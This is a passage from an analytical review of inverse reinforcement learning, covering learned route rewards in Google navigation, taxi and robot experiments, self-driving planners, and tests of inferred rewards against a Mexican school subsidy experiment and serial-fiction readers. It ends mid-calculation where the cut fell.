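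The accuracy figures hardly support that as a theory of drivers. With the most detailed reward, the new method predicted 50.3 per cent of driving routes exactly in nine test cities, compared with 50.1 per cent for maximum entropy and 49.9 per cent for the Bayesian model. Barnes and colleagues call the lead statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.051 and they used an unusually lenient threshold of 0.122. Only the maximum margin method was clearly worse, at 46.8 per cent. It had also come last of the three IRL models in Pittsburgh, as one would expect if no single reward makes everyone's route the best one.

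### Where the gain came from

The headline result is a 15.9 per cent relative improvement for driving worldwide. The share of trips whose route the model predicted exactly rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. The relative improvement for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1 per cent, but this figure comes from the test cities, because Google had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

The baseline for both figures is Google's hand-tuned cost function, which combines predicted travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. In the nine cities, Barnes and colleagues compared it with four learned rewards of increasing detail. Overlap in the table is the number of segments that the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives real trips a higher probability.

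| Reward for driving | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches | Overlap | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time only | – | 40.3% | 65.7% | – |
| Hand-tuned costs | – | 42.7% | 68.2% | – |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 69.7% | 3.9 |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 69.6% | 3.6 |
| One parameter per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 71.0% | 26.7 |
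| Network plus one parameter per segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 70.9% | 2.9 |

Learning weights for the features added 2.8 points to the exact matches, and replacing the weighted sum with a neural network added only 0.7 more. Most of the total gain of 7.6 points came from the 360 million segment parameters. Adding them to the network gained 4.0 points, and adding them directly to the hand-tuned costs gained 6.5.

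How well the segment parameters performed also depends heavily on the measure used. On their own, they predicted far more routes exactly than the weighted sum did, but gave real trips a much lower probability. Presumably the model's first choice was right more often, but when it was wrong, the model gave the road people had taken almost no probability. That is acceptable in an app that displays one route, but it would be a serious fault in a study of how strongly people prefer one road to another. Adding the neural network largely removed the problem.

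### Preferences or map repairs?

In Nottingham, Google's map listed a road as private because it has a gate. The hand-tuned costs penalised the road and sent drivers on a long, narrow detour instead. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers kept going through it. From their routes, the model learned a large positive parameter for that segment, which offset the penalty, and began to recommend the road.

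The apparent preference for that stretch of road in Nottingham came from an error in the map. The map was wrong about what drivers could do there, and since the method takes the map as given, it could explain their behaviour only by changing the reward. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch blocked by flexible posts as open to cars, and the model learned a large penalty for it. Barnes and colleagues chose the Spokane example, and another from Syracuse involving a road that is occasionally closed, by looking for the largest segment parameters in each region, so the strongest apparent preference in both Spokane and Syracuse came from a problem with the map.

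Correcting map errors may not account for most of the gain. One would expect to find such errors among the largest parameters, but there are millions of smaller ones. A modest penalty on a segment could reflect a junction where the wait is longer than Google predicts, a street that drivers find frightening, or a turn that is hard to see. Barnes and colleagues did not measure how much each of these causes contributed to the gain. One way to do so would be to correct the known map errors, refit the model, and see how much of the gain remained.

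The gain from the features is more likely to reflect travellers' preferences, since it comes from general properties such as road type and surface. But some of it may only correct the predicted travel times, as in Pittsburgh.

Until the map changes, the difference doesn't matter to someone who just wants to get across Nottingham. If an editor deleted the mistaken penalty but left the learned reward alone, the road would keep its bonus even though it no longer offset anything, and the app would recommend the road too often.

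The test also favoured the segment parameters. Barnes and colleagues separated the training and evaluation trips by date within the same two weeks, so the evaluation trips used the same roads, gates and posts. That is fair for a navigation app, but it is a weak test of whether the reward contains anything general about drivers.

### Whose choices are they?

All the trips came from people using Google's navigation, so the app had already suggested a route. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of IRL and related methods in transport, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) object that routes selected by a platform need not reveal what the population prefers. A driver who follows the suggested route without thinking mainly reveals how Google was already scoring routes. Drivers who ignored the suggestion provide better evidence of their preferences, though some of them will have missed a turn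 by mistake.

Hartert, Barnes and Abueg state in *Naturalistic Routing Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the approach assumes users in the aggregate tend to travel on optimal routes. Averaging over millions of people removes individual mistakes, but not those that most people share. Barnes and colleagues accept that, despite their efforts to filter the data, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

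They also list limits specific to their system. It uses fixed predictions of travel time instead of live ones, and each region has its own model, so what is learned in one region can't be used in another. The trips are private, so outside researchers can't rerun the analysis. Barnes reports improvements in live experiments with users, which would be a stronger test than predicting old trips, but describes them only as "intuitive wins" and gives no figures.

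### Moving a reward to another city

A segment parameter applies to only one piece of road, so it is useless in another city. To test whether the more general rewards transfer, Barnes and colleagues trained a model in each of five places and used it in the other four. The table shows the change in exact matches, in percentage points, compared with a model trained locally.

| Trained in | Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse |
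|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
| Enschede | −1.5 | 0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Nottingham | +0.4 | −2.8 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Strasbourg | +0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0 |

The average loss over the 20 moves is 2.5 points, nearly as much as learned feature weights gained over hand-tuned costs in the nine test cities. However, the two sets of cities only partly overlap.

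Barnes and colleagues attribute the losses to local preferences, but that fits the table only in part, because the losses are so uneven. Barcelona's reward lost 9.1 points in Syracuse, in New York State, while Syracuse's reward lost only 0.2 in Barcelona. If the two cities' drivers simply wanted different things, each reward should do badly in the other city. Another possibility is that Barcelona's trips provide little evidence about some features that matter in Syracuse. When few route choices in a city depend on a feature, its trips are poor evidence of the feature's weight, and a reward that gets the weight wrong loses little there. Drivers in the two cities might then want much the same things, and Barcelona's reward would do badly in Syracuse because Barcelona's roads offer too few choices that depend on those features.

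### Taxis in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, used six days of taxi traces from April 2015 on a much smaller network of 712 road links in Shanghai. They kept only the 24,470 trips that had a passenger on board and covered at least 15 links. On shorter trips, about 80 per cent of drivers took the shortest path, so the models hardly differed.

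In one study, researchers adapted adversarial IRL so that the reward could depend on the destination, and compared it with behavioural cloning, GAIL and three standard models from transport research. Adversarial IRL gave the best predictions on every measure. They then tested the models on destinations that did not appear in the training trips. With only 100 training trips, adversarial IRL beat the standard models, while cloning did far worse than both. With 10,000 trips, cloning nearly caught up. On these roads, learning a reward therefore helped mainly when data were scarce.

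To interpret the reward, Zhao and Liang used Shapley values, which measure how much each input changes a neural network's output. Distance to the destination had by far the largest effect, which they take as evidence that travellers prefer shorter routes. Travellers no doubt do, but this result is weaker evidence of it than it looks. Ordinary adversarial IRL could get stuck in loops on this road network and never arrive, so Zhao and Liang gave the reward network the shortest distance to the destination, along with the number of turns and the types of road on the shortest path. A reward for being near the destination acts much like potential shaping, because it gives the learner, at every step, information that it would otherwise have to find by planning. The large Shapley value may therefore reflect how much help the learner needed as well as what travellers want.

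The other results are easier to interpret. The reward favours main roads and going straight on, and it penalises left turns more than right turns. Zhao and Liang note that a left turn usually means a longer wait in right-hand traffic, so again the reward doesn't separate a dislike of turning from a dislike of the time it takes.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses part of the Shanghai road network but simulates the drivers, whose rewards the researchers built from fuel, comfort and time. The model that has to recover those rewards receives exactly those three quantities as inputs, whereas no one knows which quantities would be the right inputs for the real taxis.

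### One reward or many?

The students' disagreements suggest that a model should do better if each driver can have a different reward. Zhao and Liang tried this with the 50 drivers who had made the most trips, and so had the most data. Their model learned a set of numbers to describe each driver. The share of a predicted route that needed correcting fell slightly, from 24.5 to 22.3 per cent.

*Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) fitted rewards to 3,186 Arctic voyages by 202 vessels over nine shipping seasons. A nonlinear reward improved the likelihood of withheld voyages by 50.9 per cent over a linear one, but adding hidden characteristics for each vessel then reduced that likelihood by 16.5 per cent. Most of the apparent differences between vessels came from where they sailed and the conditions they met, which were already in the model's data.

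The two results are compatible. The ships averaged only 16 voyages each, so there was little to learn about any one of them, and a captain in sea ice has less freedom to follow personal preferences than a taxi driver in Shanghai. But apparent differences in preference can also come from conditions missing from the reward. If the researchers had left ice conditions out of the shared reward in the Arctic study, ships on icier routes could have seemed to have different preferences.

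### Turning a network back into weights

A transport planner usually wants a number, such as how many pounds a commuter would pay to save an hour, and a neural network doesn't supply one. *Distillation* produces a readable summary by fitting a simple model to the outputs of a network trained on the demonstrations. If a network had learned the exact shares of drivers on the three routes, a softmax model fitted to its outputs would have the same two weights as one fitted to the drivers' choices.

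Tran and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Liang and colleagues applied this idea to whole days of activities and travel, recorded in a Singapore travel survey. Liang and colleagues distilled the learned policy into readable decision rules, and separately compared the reward's short-term and long-term totals for different patterns of activity.

A clear advantage of distilling the policy is that the summary doesn't depend on which reward the network learned, because all the rewards that fit the same behaviour share the same policy. But the summary describes what makes an action likely, including where the action leads, and people may take a road they dislike to get to what lies beyond it. Tran and colleagues similarly note that a faithful summary of a learned policy need not describe what people value. A summary can also hide variation. If drivers minded unpaved roads only after dark,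 and the simple model had no feature for darkness, its single weight for unpaved roads would be too high by day and too low by night.

Tran and colleagues prefer to make part of the reward readable from the start. Their reward is a weighted sum of the features that planners care about, such as time and tolls, plus a neural network for everything else. However, the network can absorb part of a readable feature's effect. Suppose a commuter's true weights are −0.5 per minute and −1 per pound, so that she would pay £30 to save an hour. If the network absorbs −0.3 of the weight on minutes, the readable weight is only −0.2. The predictions don't change, but a planner who reads the weights will conclude that she values an hour at £12. Tran and colleagues suggest penalties that stop the network from duplicating the readable features. These penalties determine how the effect is divided between the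 two parts, which can't be determined from the routes alone.

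## Do inferred rewards make robots and self-driving cars behave well?

A wrong reward in a navigation app delays a driver by a few minutes, and she can ignore the suggestion. A robot acts on the reward directly. It searches for the actions with the highest reward, so it tends to find those whose reward is too high.

Suppose a robot arm can take 100 paths across a desk. Its reward ranks 99 of them correctly but wrongly gives the highest reward to a path that hits a laptop. The robot will hit the laptop every time, because it takes the path with the highest reward. Yet if a researcher tests the reward on random pairs of paths, it will rank at least 98 per cent of them correctly, because only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs include the bad path.

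Researchers take this risk because many rewards are hard to write. Rawat and Rust cite a 2017 remark by Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. But an engineer can tune a reward by hand until the robot behaves acceptably, or train the robot to copy people. Inferring a reward is worthwhile only if it works better than both alternatives, and few experiments have compared all three.

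### Plates and almonds

In 2016, Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on two tasks with a real robot. In the first, the robot had to place a plate gently in a given slot of a dish rack. People moved its arm through the task 20 times, covering nine positions along the rack. The robot then had to learn a tenth position between them. A trial succeeded if the plate was unbroken and in the correct slot. In the second task, after 30 demonstrations, the robot had to locate a cup by camera and pour 15 almonds into it. The score was the share of almonds that landed in the cup.

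| Method | Plate | Almonds |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier IRL method | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy trained alongside the reward | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward | 100% | 34% |

The last row is a retraining test, and the almond reward did badly on it, as many rewards later did in simulation. The plate reward may have done better because its inputs included the gripper's position relative to the correct slot, so a reward that mostly favoured getting closer to the slot would already be nearly right. The almond reward relied on camera images for the cup's position.

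The only evidence on hand-written rewards is an anecdote. Finn and colleagues tried to write a reward for the plate task, and the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. They don't report how long they tuned that reward. They also don't report how well plain copying would have worked, although every method started from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration.

### A golf cart among pedestrians

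In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) compared an inferred reward with a hand-made one much more carefully. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart along walkways and cycle lanes in the English city of Milton Keynes, producing over 25,000 demonstrations, each about 15 metres long. Laser scanners measured the surroundings, and a program divided the ground into 25-centimetre squares. For each square, a neural network took the average height, the variation in height and whether the square was visible to the scanners, and computed a penalty for driving there.

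The baseline was the cost map already in use on the group's vehicles. It treats squares where the height varies widely as obstacles, widens each obstacle to allow for the size of the cart, and rules out any square that the scanners can't see.

The researchers first measured how well each map predicted drives left out of training. They then added artificial paths that end in a collision. For each map, they set a cost limit strict enough to reject every collision path and counted how many real drives it also rejected.

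| Cost map | Negative log-likelihood of real drives | Distance between predicted and real drives | Real drives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.1 | 0.284 | 44% |
| Basic network | 69.4 | 0.221 | 47% |
| Network that pools nearby squares | 69.7 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Network that combines two scales | 65.4 | 0.200 | 21% |

All three networks predicted people's driving better than the hand-made map did, but only one was better at distinguishing safe paths from collisions. The pooling network could not exclude every collision without also excluding every real drive, because pooling loses the exact position of small obstacles. Judged only by its predictions, the pooling network would have seemed clearly better than the hand-made map.

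The demonstrations contribute to this problem. People mostly drove along the middle of the path and never hit anything, so the networks learned a lot about open ground and little about the edges of obstacles. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest adding artificial collisions to the training data.

The learned map had a bigger advantage when a scanner was slightly misaligned. A one-degree tilt makes distant flat ground look uneven. With such an error, the hand-made map rejected 97 per cent of real drives, compared with 53 per cent for the best network, which had learned from the drivers that these apparent obstacles were passable. As with the gate in Nottingham, the demonstrations compensated for a sensing error. The network would presumably have to unlearn that correction if someone straightened the scanner.

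All of these results come from recorded drives, so they don't show how the cart would behave if it followed the learned map. The map also covers only stationary obstacles, and the cart's software sets its speed separately.

### The Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did put an inferred reward in charge of a car in heavy traffic. Their planner, DriveIRL, chooses where to drive in three stages:

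1. A hand-written program proposes between 50 and 150 paths along the planned route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. A hand-written safety filter assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes hard. It discards any path that would bring the car within 1.5 metres of that vehicle if the car followed the path for one second and then braked.
3. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

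The researchers fitted the network by maximum entropy on 182,032 short recordings of expert driving in Las Vegas, about 556 hours in total. They left out recordings with lane changes, so the reward mainly determines how fast to drive and how much room to leave.

The planner was compared in simulation with a car that keeps a constant speed and with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead.

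| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Deviation from the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 0.99 | 4.0 |

DriveIRL clearly drove more like a person than the formula did. The evidence that it was safer is weaker, because collision rates of 0.3 and 0.5 per cent in 3,000 recordings would correspond to only about nine and 15 collisions. The formula gave a more comfortable ride, although the simulation exaggerates how jerky the planned driving would be.

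On the Las Vegas Strip, with a trained operator ready to take over, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the safety filter. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as at roadworks and bus stops. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only where the rules required it. This shows that the system could cope with real traffic, but the distance was far too short to measure its safety.

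Much of that safety came from parts that people had specified. One of the network's inputs is the time until the car would hit something on its current path. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed it, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent. The human's exact path was never among the proposed paths, so they normally discarded proposals that might be unsafe and treated the closest remaining match as the demonstrated path. When they chose the closest match without discarding any, the collision rate rose to 3.6 per cent.

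The DriveIRL paper doesn't compare the method with imitation, and the two are hard to separate here because fitting softmax scores to a fixed set of proposals is mathematically the same as training a classifier to predict which proposal the human would take. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes a planner with a similar design, in which the reward measures how human-like each path is. Such a reward is useful for choosing a path but explains little about what drivers want.

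### Driving in situations that nobody demonstrated

*HAD-Gen* (2025) uses simulated motorways to test the usual argument that an inferred reward should generalise better than a copied policy. It groups recorded drivers by driving style, fits a maximum entropy reward to each group, and trains policies on those rewards. In new scenarios, the simulated cars reached their goal 91 per cent of the time, over 20 per cent better than earlier approaches.

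They also collided in 6.9 per cent of attempts, or about one in 14. That rate would be disastrous on a road, but *HAD-Gen* is meant to supply realistic traffic for testing other self-driving cars. The policies were also trained extensively alongside one another in simulation, which may explain part of the improvement over earlier approaches.

Researchers who use IRL to forecast the movements of other vehicles disagree about how well it generalises. In *EscIRL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state that existing IRL approaches often perform poorly in new driving scenarios, and they offer a method meant to fix this. *Generalizable Trajectory Prediction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Mamba-Graph Architecture* (2025) reports that its own IRL method generalised to unseen scenarios at junctions and roundabouts 2.3 times better than other approaches. A forecaster can do well by being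 right on average, but a car that acts on the reward has to avoid the rare path whose inferred reward is far too high.

### A mug, a laptop and an instruction

The most recent trials on a physical robot test the method in which a language model marks the parts of a scene that matter. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. *Masked IRL* defines a user's preference by five features: the mug's angle and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature is good, bad or irrelevant, which allows 242 preferences.

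The baseline was an IRL method that received the same instructions but no information about which parts of the scene to ignore. In simulation, it needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

For the physical trials, two experts moved the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues then tested the learned reward on preferences that were not in the training data, using it to choose a path from a test set. They measured how far the chosen path fell short of the best one in the set. The average shortfall was 44.8 per cent smaller than the baseline's, and 59.4 per cent smaller when a person's correct list of relevant details replaced the language model's.

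The language model's lists erred mainly by including irrelevant details. With clear instructions, the model never missed a relevant detail, but about a fifth of those it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With vague instructions such as "stay away", nearly half were irrelevant. That share fell to about 30 per cent when a second language model first clarified the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path.

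These are human demonstrations on a real robot, but the reward behind them was designed, since the experts were acting out preferences that the researchers had given them. Hwang and colleagues could calculate a shortfall only because of this. Choosing from a fixed set of paths is also much safer than planning. In the example of the 100 paths, the robot would not hit the laptop if the one path that hits it happened to be missing from the set. An arm that can plan any path has far more opportunities to make such a mistake.

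The trials include no comparison with imitation or a hand-tuned reward, and no figure for how often the arm delivered the mug as the user wanted. Shipps (2026), in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details*, says the intended uses are chores in homes, offices and factories, where a robot would have to plan its own movements.

### Copying people and writing the rest by hand

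The self-driving company Waymo tried a different combination. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy on over 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, partly by copying and partly by reinforcement learning. They wrote the reward themselves, penalising only coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road, and relied on copying for everything else.

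The policy was tested in simulated ten-second drives, and a drive counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Another program had ranked the drives by difficulty, and all the methods in the table trained on the hardest tenth of the data.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of drives | Failures, all drives | Distance covered, compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
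| Adversarial imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Written reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus written reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

The 38 per cent reduction that the paper reports is the drop from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent, so it applies only to the hardest drives. Across all drives, adversarial imitation had slightly fewer failures. It is also the method in the table closest to IRL, but like GAIL it uses its inferred reward only during training. None of these results shows how a reward inferred from the same drives would have performed if the researchers had kept it and trained a new policy on it.

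Policies can exploit simple written rewards too. This one doesn't reward the car for making progress, and the policy trained on it alone covered only 71 per cent of the human's distance. In one drive it slowed down at a junction and another car hit it from behind. The reward also doesn't take lanes into account. Of 40 failures by the combined policy that Lu and colleagues examined, seven were caused by the car straying into another lane, compared with none of 40 for adversarial imitation. Adding a small reward for progress helped the car cover more distance without making it much less safe, but a large one led to more failures.

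The simulation probably makes the combined policy look worse than it is. The other vehicles replay their recorded movements and can't react, so a car that drives more slowly than the original may be hit through no fault of its own. Such collisions accounted for 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, but only six of adversarial imitation's 40.

The golf cart had the same underlying difficulty. Good drivers almost never crash, so a record of their driving contains little evidence of how bad a crash is. An engineer can write that part of the reward in a line or two. Smooth, considerate driving is much harder to specify, but the record contains many examples of it. DriveIRL similarly combines a hand-written safety filter with a learned score for everything the filter allows.

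### Racing, where the goal is easy to write

Racing doesn't require inferring a reward from human drivers, because the goal is a low lap time. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent beat the fastest human lap in all three settings of a racing game, by between 0.04 and 0.62 seconds. Training the agent to imitate human players first did not improve the final result.

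In *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024), the fastest agent generally matched or beat the human drivers in one car, but expert drivers consistently beat it in another.

A good lap time also doesn't make an agent drive like a person. Lap time is the correct reward for winning, but it leaves out much of what distinguishes one fast driver from another. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving*, studied people and a reinforcement learning agent in a professional simulator, looking for patterns in human driving that could improve such agents. Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, wanted an agent that could judge changes to a racing car's set-up. Their reinforcement learning agent drove as fast as the best human drivers, but they had to add imitation to make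 its driving more human-like. Human-like driving matters here because the best set-up for the agent may not suit the person who will race the car.

### What robot builders use now

By 2026, robot learning relied much more on imitation than on inferred rewards. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook based on a Stanford course, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards single models that turn sensor readings directly into actions. The best-known examples are vision-language-action models, which take in images and written instructions and output movements. A model that learns to do this from demonstrations doesn't need an explicit reward. Older designs with separate planning stages are still in use, and inferred rewards fit into them more easily because a planner needs something to maximise.

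The survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis suggests the same, although it isn't limited to robots. Of the 31 works it reviews in detail, 15 learn from records of states and actions, 11 learn without access to the demonstrator's actions, and only five use IRL. Seven of the 15 that learn from states and actions use adversarial methods like GAIL. The selection reflects the authors' interests, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

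One likely reason for the imbalance is that a robot can learn to copy from recordings alone, but also needs a planner or long practice to use an inferred reward. With enough recordings, the extra step may gain little, as with the Shanghai taxis. So recent IRL work on robots and cars tends to emphasise how few demonstrations it needs, as both *Masked IRL* and *EscIRL* do.

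## Do inferred rewards predict what people and animals do when conditions change?

When nobody designed the reward, the most demanding test of an inferred reward is to predict how the same demonstrators will behave after conditions change, then compare the prediction with what they do. A reward that only summarises past choices should fail this test.

Fit to past behaviour is much weaker evidence than correct prediction under changed conditions, because the log-policy reward (the log of each action's probability under the observed policy) fits any record perfectly. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, note that economists commonly try several versions of a model and keep one that fits, which makes the final fit less impressive.

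A forecast of later behaviour is a useful test of an inferred reward only if it could easily have been wrong. Todd and Wolpin describe a 1997 study by Keane and Wolpin, who fitted a model of career choice to American men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their occupations up to the age of 44. Careers change fairly steadily with age, so even a poor model with the right age trend could do well. A sudden change in the rules is a more informative test. In 1982, a firm offered its workers over 55 a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) fitted a model of forward-looking workers to retirements before the offer, and it forecast the effect of the bonus better than a statistical model with no reward in it.

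Such a forecast tests different parts of the inferred reward depending on what changed. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping lead to the same response to a known bonus, so a correct forecast of that response supports the estimated weight on money, but not the way the reward divides credit between an action and what follows it. Testing that division requires changing where actions lead.

### A school subsidy in rural Mexico

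In 1997, Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. The monthly payment started at 70 pesos for a child in third grade and rose to 255 for a girl or 225 for a boy in ninth grade. Together with some extra aid for food, these payments made up about a quarter of a typical family's income. To measure the effect, the programme's designers randomly chose 320 of 506 villages where families would begin receiving payments in the autumn of 1998. The other 186 villages served as controls.

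In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Todd and Wolpin used this experiment to test a model of the kind Rust had applied to bus engines. They studied landless families, 1,362 in the control villages and 1,949 in the treatment villages. They fitted the model to both groups' decisions before the payments began and to the control group's decisions the following year, so no family in the fitting data had yet received the subsidy.

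In the model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from age 12, works for pay. The couple's reward depends on what the family can consume, how many children it has, how much schooling they have completed and how much they help at home. The couple plans ahead until the woman is 59.

Families also belong to one of three hidden types with different preferences. The largest type, 56 per cent of families, sends about 85 per cent of its 12- to 15-year-olds to school. The second largest, 36 per cent, sends only 37 per cent of girls and 50 per cent of boys that age. Todd and Wolpin chose all the features by hand, and chose the exact formula partly by how well it fitted.

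### Forecasting a subsidy from children's wages

School was free in every village, so no family in the data had faced a different price. But families also gave up what a child could earn when they sent the child to school, and those earnings varied.

Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a simplified family that has one child and thinks only about the present. Suppose the family values a year of school at α pesos, plus a random amount ε that the observer can't see, and the child could earn w pesos. The family chooses school if

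α + ε > w

With a subsidy of b pesos, it chooses school if α + ε + b > w, which is the same as

α + ε > w − b

A subsidy of b should therefore have the same effect as lowering the wage by b. Suppose 60 per cent of children attend school where they could earn 6,000 pesos a year, and 75 per cent attend where they could earn 4,500. The model then predicts that a subsidy of 1,500 pesos would raise attendance in the higher-wage area from 60 to 75 per cent, although nobody there has ever received one.

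The forecast depends on wages varying for reasons unrelated to how much families value school. In the full model, this variation comes mainly from the village's distance to the nearest city, which is assumed to affect wages but not preferences. If children near cities could earn more and their parents also cared more about school, families would look less sensitive to money than they are.

The forecast also assumes that families value a peso of subsidy as much as a peso of a child's wages. A family might well treat money meant for schooling differently from money a child earns, and data from unsubsidised families could not show whether it does. Todd and Wolpin mention a rival model that allows for this difference, but its developers could estimate the difference only because they used data from families in the subsidised villages after the payments began.

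### Predicted and observed attendance

To make the forecast, Todd and Wolpin added the subsidy to each family's income whenever a child attended school, then solved the planning problem again. The table shows the percentage of 12- to 15-year-olds attending school in the year that began in 1998. The first row is a check against data they used for fitting, and the second is the real forecast.

| | Girls, observed | Girls, predicted | Boys, observed | Boys, predicted |
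|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control villages, no subsidy | 66.5 | 61.8 | 72.5 | 68.8 |
| Villages with the subsidy | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Difference | 7.9 | 13.1 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

The forecasts in the second row are within one percentage point of the observed figures. A policy copied from the control villages would have predicted about 66.5 per cent for girls and 72.5 for boys, because it cannot account for a subsidy. The model also predicted that 22.3 per cent of the girls and 15.0 per cent of the boys would be at home, compared with the observed 21.2 and 14.9.

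The model does worse in the third row. It predicted attendance with the subsidy correctly but underestimated attendance without it, so it overestimated the subsidy's effect. Todd and Wolpin measure the predicted effect differently, by subtracting observed attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. Depending on the group of families, this gives an effect of 6.4 to 10.1 points for girls and 7.7 to 10.8 for boys. Three ways of calculating the effect from the experiment give 7.9 to 11.5 points for girls and 3.1 to 6.8 for boys. By this measure, the forecast was about right for girls but too high for boys under all three calculations.

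The model's largest errors were for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished primary school but were behind for their age. Many had already stopped attending school, so a subsidy could make the most difference for them. The model predicted that 58.7 per cent of these girls and 66.7 per cent of these boys would attend with the subsidy, but only 51.5 and 58.3 per cent did.

The experiment was too small to show how serious these errors are. The subsidised group contained only 223 girls and 262 boys aged 12 to 15, so the observed differences in the table would have standard errors of four to five points even if each child's attendance were independent of the others'. The boys' figure of 3.8 is therefore compatible with the predicted 8.3, but also with no effect. In the full sample, which included families with land, the effect on boys was larger and similar to the effect on girls. This suggests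 that the small effect among landless boys was partly chance, unless landless families respond differently.

The model also overestimated working children's wages by about 10 per cent for boys and 28 per cent for girls. This error is more of a concern because the forecast relies on wages to estimate how families respond to money.

Todd and Wolpin conclude that the forecast was accurate, though more so for girls than for boys. That seems fair for attendance but generous for the size of the subsidy's effect. The result is still good evidence that the reward captured roughly the right trade-off between money and schooling, even though it was inferred without seeing any family respond to a subsidy.

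### What one successful forecast supports

Todd and Wolpin also used their model to forecast the effects of untried policies. They predicted that the original subsidy would add 0.54 years to the average child's schooling if it were available throughout the parents' marriage. Stopping the payments for grades three to five and raising the others by 43 per cent would cost about the same and add a further 0.14 years for girls and 0.11 for boys. An unconditional grant of 5,000 pesos a year would produce only about a fifth of the original subsidy's gain, at nine times the cost per family.

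The experiment supports these forecasts to different degrees. The forecast for moving money between grades relies on the same trade-off between money and schooling as the subsidy itself. The forecast for the unconditional grant depends on how much schooling families choose when they become richer but school becomes no cheaper. PROGRESA made families richer and school cheaper at the same time, so the model's success in predicting its effects doesn't show that the model would correctly predict the effect of income alone.

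A nationwide programme could also change conditions that the model treats as fixed, such as children's wages. If fewer children looked for work, employers might have to pay the others more. Todd and Wolpin calculate that a 25 per cent rise in children's wages would reduce the gain in schooling to 85 per cent of its original size for girls and 69 per cent for boys. The reward is the same in both calculations, but an accurate forecast would also need a model of the labour market.

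### Readers of serial fiction

Researchers wrote the list of features for the families' reward. *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026), a study of serial fiction, instead used the text of the episodes, along with 15 months of reading and payment records from a fiction platform. A reader who finishes an episode can pay for the next one, wait until it becomes free, or leave.

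The method extends adversarial IRL, whose guarantee fails when the reward depends on actions. Rawat and Rust explain that Lee and colleagues replaced the missing guarantee with two assumptions about leaving. Leaving has a reward of zero at every point in the story, and nothing of value follows it. These assumptions fix the shaping potential h. In adversarial IRL, the finished network satisfies

log π(a | s) = g(s, a) + β h(s′) − h(s)

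when outcomes are certain. For leaving, both g and h(s′) are zero, so h(s) = −log π(leave | s). The value of being at a given point in the story therefore follows directly from how few readers leave there, and the reward for reading on follows from the values.

Suppose, leaving aside the option to wait, that 10 per cent of readers leave when they reach chapter 5 and the rest read it. At chapter 6, only 5 per cent leave. The value of reaching chapter 5 is −log 0.10, or 2.30, and the value of reaching chapter 6 is −log 0.05, or 3.00. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for reading chapter 5 is

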